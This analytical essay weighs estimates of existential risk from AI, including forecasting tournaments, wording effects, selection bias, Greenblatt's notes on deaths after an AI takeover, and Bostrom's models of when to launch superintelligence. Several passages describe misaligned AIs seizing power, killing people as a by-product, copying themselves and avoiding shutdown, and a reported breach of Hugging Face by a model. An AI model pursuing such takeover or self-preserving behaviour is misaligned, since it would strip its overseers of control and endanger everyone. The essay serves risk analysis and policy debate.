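Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. Englander agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

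In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger. They think that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their figures, and that a liberal state shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a sensible principle about who has to persuade whom, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

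Doubt about an argument can even raise a low estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is. The total risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure. The same calculation lowers very high estimates. If someone's argument gives 99%, but they think it has a 50% chance of being flawed and would estimate 5% if it were, their overall estimate should be 52%. Distrust of the arguments is therefore a reason to avoid both extremes, Yampolskiy's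 99.99% as much as a confident estimate of zero.

The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war have the same defects, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore nuclear war. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. An estimate could be extrapolated from the one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but it wouldn't change even if Vladimir Putin announced that he was starting a nuclear war.

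The comparison with nuclear risk is fair, though the group accepts that AI risk is harder to estimate. There has been a nuclear war, the weapons exist, and people know what they do. The disagreement over AI is also many times larger. But governments could build hotlines and sign arms treaties without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agreed that the danger was serious. The example is therefore better evidence that officials can act without precise numbers than that the numbers are sound.

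Narayanan and Kapoor compare estimates of AI risk to an announcement, made without evidence, that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody should believe. A reader writing on AI as Normal Technology changed the example. If people had reliable but vague information that aliens would arrive in 20 years, they would be foolish not to prepare, even with no comparable events or theory to go on. Which example fits depends on how likely superintelligence is. The case that it is likely is much stronger than when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2024, because AI has advanced so far since then. That case still doesn't show that a superintelligence would be hostile, just as news of the aliens' arrival wouldn't show that they were hostile.

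A government that refuses to use probability estimates still has to decide how much to spend and what to give up. Another comment on AI as Normal Technology argues that any ranking of priorities reflects a judgment about likelihood, whether or not anyone states it. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) responds to an attack on superforecasting by Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare disasters. It asks how he and his colleagues can justify extreme precaution without tacit judgments of probability. Anyone who wants to halt AI as a precaution but thinks nobody can estimate the risk would find that question hard to answer.

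Leaving the number out also has dangers. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* recalls that in 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had a "fair chance". Giving a number doesn't prevent misunderstanding, though. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. But because she gave a number, her listeners could see what she meant and object to it.

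### An experiment with the wording

An estimate deserves little trust if it depends on how the question is asked. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100, close to the tournament experts' 6%.

The institute then asked people from the same sample the question in a different way. It showed them ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

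Few people can have changed their minds that much. They probably felt that extinction was very unlikely and looked for a number to match. 5% seems small on a scale from 0 to 100%, but enormous next to the odds of dying from lightning. The follow-up changed both the form of the answer and the examples people saw, so it doesn't show which change mattered more.

Other research suggests that both methods distort small probabilities. *1-in-X bias* found, in five experiments on health risks with 975 people in all, that a risk seems larger as "1 in 12" than as "3 in 36". Someone who wants to express a slight worry in that form may therefore choose a larger X, though this is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 750,000-fold difference between 5% and 1 in 15 million. Percentages tend to push answers up. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that people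 tend to overestimate rare events and avoid answers near 0 or 100%. Errors near zero can also be larger upwards than downwards, because someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can answer five percentage points too high but not five too low. So neither figure is a good guide to what the graduates believed, and both are even worse guides to the risk itself.

Experts and superforecasters probably shift much less. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and an expert who has argued about p(doom) for years has a number ready. But wording affects AI researchers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of them, sometimes asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability and sometimes for the probability by a given year. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the choice between them affected the answers to every forecasting question.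 The effect on the graduates was so large that even a far weaker one could turn an expert's 3% into a small fraction of 1%.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor trust forecasts of AI milestones more, because forecasters can build up a record on them. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results.

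Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. The experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%, to the scores that AI went on to achieve on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Four misses in the same direction are harder to excuse than one, since even a careful forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen. But all four may have happened because language models improved faster than most people expected.

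The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed. Across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

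These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That success is a poor reason to use them for extinction. Anyone alive to check a yearly prediction that humanity will survive will find that it has always been right, however high the risk was.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks. Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusts the estimates at all should trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. The tournament's record doesn't support that, nor does it show that the experts' risk estimates are better. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but someone can foresee what AI will be able to do and still misjudge whether it will kill people.

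The tournament asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, as a substitute for scoring answers about 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from all causes at 0.4%, and the fifth who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This also seems to favour the low estimates, perhaps because people who understand both sides end up less worried. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate will tend to guess too high for everyone else. That could produce the same pattern even if the high estimates were right.

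Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a more recent set of forecasts, made for the end of 2025 by 421 people. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. They predicted several technical results well. For example, their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised to "high" its rating for the danger of its models helping someone make biological or similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. But they overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

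So people who fear AI don't exaggerate everything about it. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were also about equally accurate, so a year of results did little to settle even the argument over timing. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters get feedback on existential risk slowly, and that nobody knows which short-term results are good substitutes for the long-term ones.

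### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Forecasters in the tournament had four months and money at stake, but neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller group in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to find out why.

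The project recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned experts through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

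The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged during the project. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their figures said that the project's arguments weren't the reason.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without developing those abilities.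 Yet for a typical pair with one person from each side, the institute expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points.

The two sides also differed on what evidence would change their estimates. The most informative questions for the sceptics were about lethal new technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. For the concerned group, they were about alignment, so a finding that moved one side might not move the other. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, would have moved neither side much. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a real demonstration of the kind the sceptics had in mind, but OpenAI had told the model to attempt advanced attacks, so a sceptic could reasonably say that it showed ability rather than a tendency to seek power.

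The participants disagreed much less about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction.

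The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and no test available before 2030 could show which is the better guide to 2100. The sceptics, who did not claim that AI is safe, relied heavily on the assumption that it would take centuries to overtake people in every way that matters. Recent progress has made that assumption harder to defend.

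### Who answers, and which way it pushes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection bias inflates the estimates. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and that belief can easily lead them to think it could be extremely dangerous. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Even the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so people with a high p(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting.

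There are also pressures toward low estimates, which they leave out on purpose. People who think AI could kill everyone may refuse to work on making it more capable, so a survey of people who publish AI research will miss some of them. Researchers also have careers, and often shares, that depend on AI being a good thing. Superforecasters earned the title on questions about the next few years, where expecting little change is usually right.

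Survey estimates may also be skewed if the people who reply differ from those who don't. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a low response rate, and so did an earlier one, at about 17% according to a critic in the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* collected public information on the people who didn't reply, such as their seniority and citation counts. This information can show whether the people who answered were more junior than the rest, but not whether they were more worried about AI.

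Suppose 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something like extinction, and researchers who held that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest. Their share of everyone invited would then be 25%. That is a serious error, but a large minority would still be worried, and Grace's evidence about the 2023 survey makes such a large difference in response rates unlikely.

About half the experts in the tournament dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who left may have been busy, bored or unconvinced that the question mattered, so it is unclear whether their absence raised or lowered the estimates. Selection bias is clearest where the organisers chose people for their views, as they did for the concerned group in 2023.

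Averaging more answers reduces random error but not a bias that everyone shares. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians may now serve as anchors. A forecaster who is paid for predicting what others will say has good reason to start from a number everyone has seen, so future estimates could agree more closely without being more accurate.

### What the numbers are still good for

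CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests reporting ignorance separately from chance. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But she knows of only one star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6. The three sides she hasn't seen could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two is due to her ignorance of those three sides. For AI, officials would ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and then how strong it is that one won't.

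Reporting separate values for Belief (how strongly the evidence supports a claim) and Plausibility (how far the evidence leaves it possible) would stop people from treating a guess of 5% like an insurer's 5%, which is based on past claims. But for existential catastrophe from AI, Belief might be near zero and Plausibility near one, and an official who has to choose a policy soon can do little with that.

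A policymaker can work backwards from the decision, by calculating how high the probability must be to justify a measure. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the measure is worth taking when the probability exceeds C / (r × L). For example, if monitoring costs 0.001% of L and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth having at any probability above 0.01%. If a long halt costs 1% of L and removes half the risk, it is worthwhile above 2%.

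These costs are invented, but they show when the disagreement matters. The official should pay for the monitoring whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, so she doesn't need to decide which forecasters to believe. She does need to decide for the halt, because its benefit is five times its cost at 10% but only a twentieth of its cost at 0.1%. She would make the same two choices using the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or the median safety leader's 25%. The method fails if someone treats the loss as infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice.

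The fraction r needs as much attention as p. One comment on AI as Normal Technology points out that an asteroid has a natural baseline, the chance that it hits if nobody acts. AI has none, because people build it and try to make it controllable simply in order to sell it. Probabilities can still be useful here, though the comment concludes otherwise. Forecasters can estimate the risk with and without a certain law, and the difference is what a legislator needs. The estimates would still be guesses, but about something she controls. They would also reveal a disagreement that a single p(doom) hides. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably make r negative, in which case no value of p could justify the restriction.

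## What catastrophe would cost and what delay would cost

Anyone deciding whether to hold back superintelligence has to compare what a catastrophe would destroy with what people would go without, and how many of them would die, during a delay. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still estimate these losses very differently, mainly because they disagree about whose lives to count.

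### What a takeover would do to people

An AI takeover need not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing practically all power while flagrantly defying their developers' intentions, with no human group controlling them. His definition of death goes beyond biological death to include, for example, an AI remaking someone's personality without consent. He warns that he wrote the notes quickly and that the subject is very speculative.

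Most of the extinction risk in his estimate, about 15 percentage points, comes from rapid industrial growth after the takeover. The AIs might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and people would die as a by-product. Another 5 points or so come from the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AIs win or stay in power. The last 4 points come from AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because training left them with odd preferences about humans. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity and brings the expected death toll to about half.

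Greenblatt thinks AIs with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing all of them. But sparing people would probably slow the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by less than a billionth, so a very slight preference for doing so might be enough. He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have some motive to spare people, either because they cared a little or because other powerful beings, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because several AIs were racing one another and none could risk the delay.

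The 85% is the weakest number here. A reader who replied to Greenblatt followed the same reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that training good enough to instill real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. A billionth of the reachable universe is also still a great many stars, and an AI with unlimited wants might not give them up. However, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an older forum discussion, puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. All of these estimates are guesses about the motives of systems that nobody has built.

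Still, the guesses show that treating "takeover" and "extinction" as the same forecast is misleading. On Greenblatt's figures, a 10% chance of takeover implies a 2.5% chance of extinction and, with about eight billion people alive, about 400 million expected deaths.

### Whether losing control is enough

Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change anyone's plans much, because the survivors would have lost control of the future either way. That loss of control is the main reason for calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. Suppose everyone now alive goes on living comfortably after a takeover, but a future that could have held a thousand times as many good lives goes to AIs whose aims no human would find worthwhile. About 99.9% of the expected value would be lost. This easily meets Greaves's criterion that the loss from an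 existential catastrophe must be nearly as great as the loss from extinction.

Some people, including a few of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, wouldn't count every kind of human disempowerment as a disaster, because they think a future run by AIs might be good. The AIs might share many human values or have worthwhile lives of their own, and then much of the future's value would survive even though people no longer decided anything.

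Other people resist it because they care mainly about those who are alive now. To them, a long and comfortable life under AI rule would be a serious loss of freedom, but far less bad than everyone dying. They would also say that nobody has lost the thousandfold future in the example, because the people who would have lived in it will never exist. So the disagreement over disempowerment is partly about how much future generations matter.

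### The value of future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the best-known argument that future people matter enormously. He argued that very advanced technology could let a vast population live happily across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in developing it loses a huge number of worthwhile lives. He nonetheless concluded that utilitarians, who want the most total wellbeing, should maximise the probability that humanity ever expands into space, rather than the speed at which it does so.

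Simple arithmetic explains why. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of one year gives up about a billionth of it. One percentage point of extinction risk gives up a hundredth, which is as much as ten million years of delay. (Bostrom's title refers to the loss from delay. Later writers often use the phrase for the loss when expansion fails altogether, as *astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out.)

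Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice*. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humanity has existed for only a few hundred thousand. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. An existential catastrophe would therefore prevent almost everything that people could have done. Ord also gives a reason that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. He thinks people living now have a duty to earlier generations to pass on what those generations built.

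The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this reasoning assumes humanity would otherwise last a very long time. If the chance of extinction in each century is r, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries, which is 1,000 centuries at 0.1% but only five at 20%. A one-time danger with a 10% chance of killing everyone would shorten that expected future by 100 centuries if the continuing risk is 0.1%, but by only half a century if it is 20%. So people who think existential risk is high and will stay high have much less reason than they suppose to make great sacrifices to survive any one danger.

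The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, but thinks that later centuries could be far safer if people learn to manage their technology. If the risk were 20% per century for two centuries and then fell to 0.1% per century, humanity could expect to last about 640 centuries. Thorstad doubts there are good grounds for expecting such a steep and lasting fall.

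Thorstad may be right that the risk is unlikely to fall, but even a small chance that it will makes a large difference. Someone who gives a fall a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk of extinction each century forever, should still expect humanity to last about 69 centuries, nearly fourteen times the five she would expect if she ruled out a fall. His objection is very effective against anyone who multiplies a risk by a billion years as though those years were guaranteed, but it doesn't show that extinction would be no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

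Superintelligence is also one of the few things that might cause such a fall in risk, since it could help people prevent wars and pandemics. Even someone willing to wait a long time for a safe superintelligence therefore has a reason to want one eventually.

### The case for haste

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what follows if only people alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine everyone now living will die too, most of them within a few decades. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. On this view, a halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want is also dangerous.

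His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, and it needs three quantities:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference down.
- If the launch succeeds, the average person has about 1,400 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that rate for life would live for 1/0.0007 years on average.
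- If the launch fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once.

Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x would have to be below 33%. Who gets the treatment also matters, as one reader objected in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If 1% of people lived for 1,400 years after a successful launch and the rest for the usual 40, the average would be about 54 years and the limit would fall to 25%.

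Bostrom adds that x stands for extinction, or more generally for the expected share of people who die. He cites Greenblatt's notes on why a misaligned superintelligence might spare many people, so he thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97% and plausibly as high as 100%. That follows only if the survivors of a takeover also get the very long lives. If half of all people died and the others lived out their normal 40 years, life expectancy would halve.

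### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model asks for the best date. Before the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch they die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 a year. The risk that a launch at time t kills everyone starts at P₀ and shrinks steadily as safety research advances, so that P(t) = P₀e^(−rt). The expected years of life are then

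E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk is already below that level, it is best to launch now.

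Some of the resulting waits look like this:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
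| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reran the model noticed the slip, and his formula confirms it.)

In the model, the longest waits are best when the risk is high and falls slowly. Waits are shorter if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or if it achieves almost nothing, because people who wait die without gaining any safety. The model therefore has the uncomfortable implication that someone who thinks the risk is 80% and has no hope for alignment research should launch at once.

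The waits also depend on how people value a very long life. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so Bostrom tries making each extra year worth less than the one before. He also tries discounting future life by 3% a year and assuming that life after the launch is twice as good. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, these changes matter little. The basic wait of 9.4 years becomes 11.3 with the discount, 6.7 with the discount and the better life, and 8.4 with all three.

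For a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best policy shifts from launching now to waiting 29 years, back to launching now, and then to waiting 4.4 years as the assumptions change. Nobody knows how fast safety research is reducing the risk, so nobody knows whether this case applies.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch suits them better than people who are young and comfortable. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this would make the best date earlier.

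### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to change over time, since a steady rate is convenient to assume but probably unrealistic. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once a developer has a system ready to launch, they can test it under confinement and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months at that stage, then perhaps a year of slower but still fast progress, and diminishing returns after that.

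In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, sometimes sooner than developers otherwise would, and then to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developer also tests the system during the pause and uses the results to decide when to launch.

A pause at that point has its own dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how an AI lab should pace its work, distinguishes the danger of advancing capabilities further from the danger of the capabilities a lab already has. A pause stops only the first. The second depends on how capable the lab's system is and how well safety work protects against it, so a month of waiting once a lab has AGI is probably more dangerous than a month of waiting today. Even an unreleased system can do harm, as the Hugging Face breach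 showed.

Bostrom accepts that nearly complete AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make new bioweapons. He takes this as a reason to keep the pause short, but it is just as good a reason to do some of the waiting earlier, when waiting is safer. His plan is better only if most of the useful safety work needs the finished system. That is plausible for testing, but less so for basic research into how to give an AI the right goals.

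The plan also needs a developer who is able to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says that any lead today is only a few months. A pause of two or three years would therefore need the agreement of competitors, and probably of governments, and they would have to prepare for it while everyone was still rushing to develop the technology.

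He says that the analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy. The models leave out future generations, and he asks readers not to fix on the exact numbers. They also assume that one person could simply set the launch date, whereas in reality a badly run pause could make things worse. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban.

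### A simplified launch rule

A cruder model than Bostrom's makes it easier to see what depends on future generations. It ignores the value of life before the launch, so the only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching a successful launch. Let P be the risk of launching today, k the fraction by which safety research reduces that risk each year, and m the yearly chance that humanity is lost while waiting.

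One more year of waiting lowers the risk by about k × P. It costs about m × (1 − P), because those who are lost in the meantime might have lived to see a launch that succeeded. It is time to launch when the two are equal:

k × P = m × (1 − P), which gives P = m/(m + k).

In this example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. If only people now alive count, m is ordinary mortality, about 2.5% a year. The first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk, against a loss from mortality equivalent to 1.25 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss when the risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20%. That takes about nine years, close to the 9.4 years in Bostrom's fuller model.

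For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, m should instead be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys that future, because individual deaths don't end it. If that chance is 0.1%, the right moment comes when the risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes about 39 years.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see success | Chance that humanity does |
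|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Both kinds of reasoner would reject launching now. They disagree about whether to wait through the next thirty years, during which humanity's chances improve by 16 percentage points but more than half of the people who were alive after nine years die of ordinary causes.

The yearly hazard of 0.1% is an assumption, and a low one if existing AI systems are dangerous. If the yearly hazard to humanity were 1%, the best date would come after about 17 years, when the risk would be 9%. The result also depends on safety research continuing to cut the risk by a tenth every year for decades, even though researchers would solve the easiest problems first. If progress stopped at a risk of 5%, waiting longer would not lower it to 1%.

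### Who counts, and who decides

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have mostly attacked its choice to count only living people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said in a discussion of the paper that any earlier generation reasoning this way would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another critic that he wouldn't endorse this "person-affecting" view all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth and so worth working out by itself. He answered Habryka that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

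Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. He is right, and even a little concern for the future changes the numbers a lot. One reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. These people would expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%.

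It is unclear how many people feel even that much concern. Another participant cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the question in its plainest form didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But someone who thinks extinction would be very bad, though not uniquely bad, might well give up a tenth of a thousand-year life to prevent it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to how the paper treats the living as well. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that the paper measures their wellbeing but largely ignores what they want. He suspects that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in return for some chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would refuse whether that chance was 95%, 20% or even 1%. Jan Kulveit similarly argued in the forum discussion that a calculation in years of life leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for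 the world not to end.

Bostrom thinks love for children and grandchildren roughly cancels out, since the young also love parents and grandparents who can't wait long. That may be true among the living, but it doesn't account for people's concern for descendants not yet born. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others assume, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to prolong their own.

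Surgery also requires the patient's consent. Häggström thinks that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but that the builders of superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that the paper omits this. Bostrom's answer to Kulveit applies here too. He said that a patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the odds to inform it, whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand, because in practice a few companies and governments are making the decision without asking anyone else.

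The most uncomfortable objection, also from the forum, uses a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to mean the share of people who die. On the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble is worse.

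Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing people and letting a technology develop, and some people mind unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These points are reasonable, but each brings in a value that the calculation leaves out. If those values count, 97% can't serve as an upper limit on the risk people should accept.

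Some readers worried about outcomes worse than death. A small group that controlled an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a model that counts years of life would score long lives in servitude as a success. Adding a quality-of-life term can't fix this if the term always rates life after a successful launch at least as high as life now, as it does in Bostrom's versions.

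Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed and drop its qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström accuses Bostrom himself of setting up a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If anyone calls the paper's conclusions reckless, Häggström writes, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Häggström also dreads the paper's influence on policymakers. In 2016 he had a similar worry about an earlier calculation of Bostrom's that favored caution over speed. Bostrom had calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In both cases one enormous quantity almost entirely determines the result: 1,400 years of life in the paper, and the whole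 human future in the earlier calculation.

Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only cure for ageing, since ordinary medicine or narrower AI built for medical research might slow it without anyone launching a system that could kill everybody. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

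He doubts that such treatments will come quickly, because clinical trials take years and new drugs take even longer to reach most of the world. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely they are, although much depends on them. Under the simplified rule, if medicine cut yearly mortality from 2.5% to 1%, the best launch date for people now alive would move from 9 years away to 17, and the risk they accepted at launch would fall from 20% to 9%.

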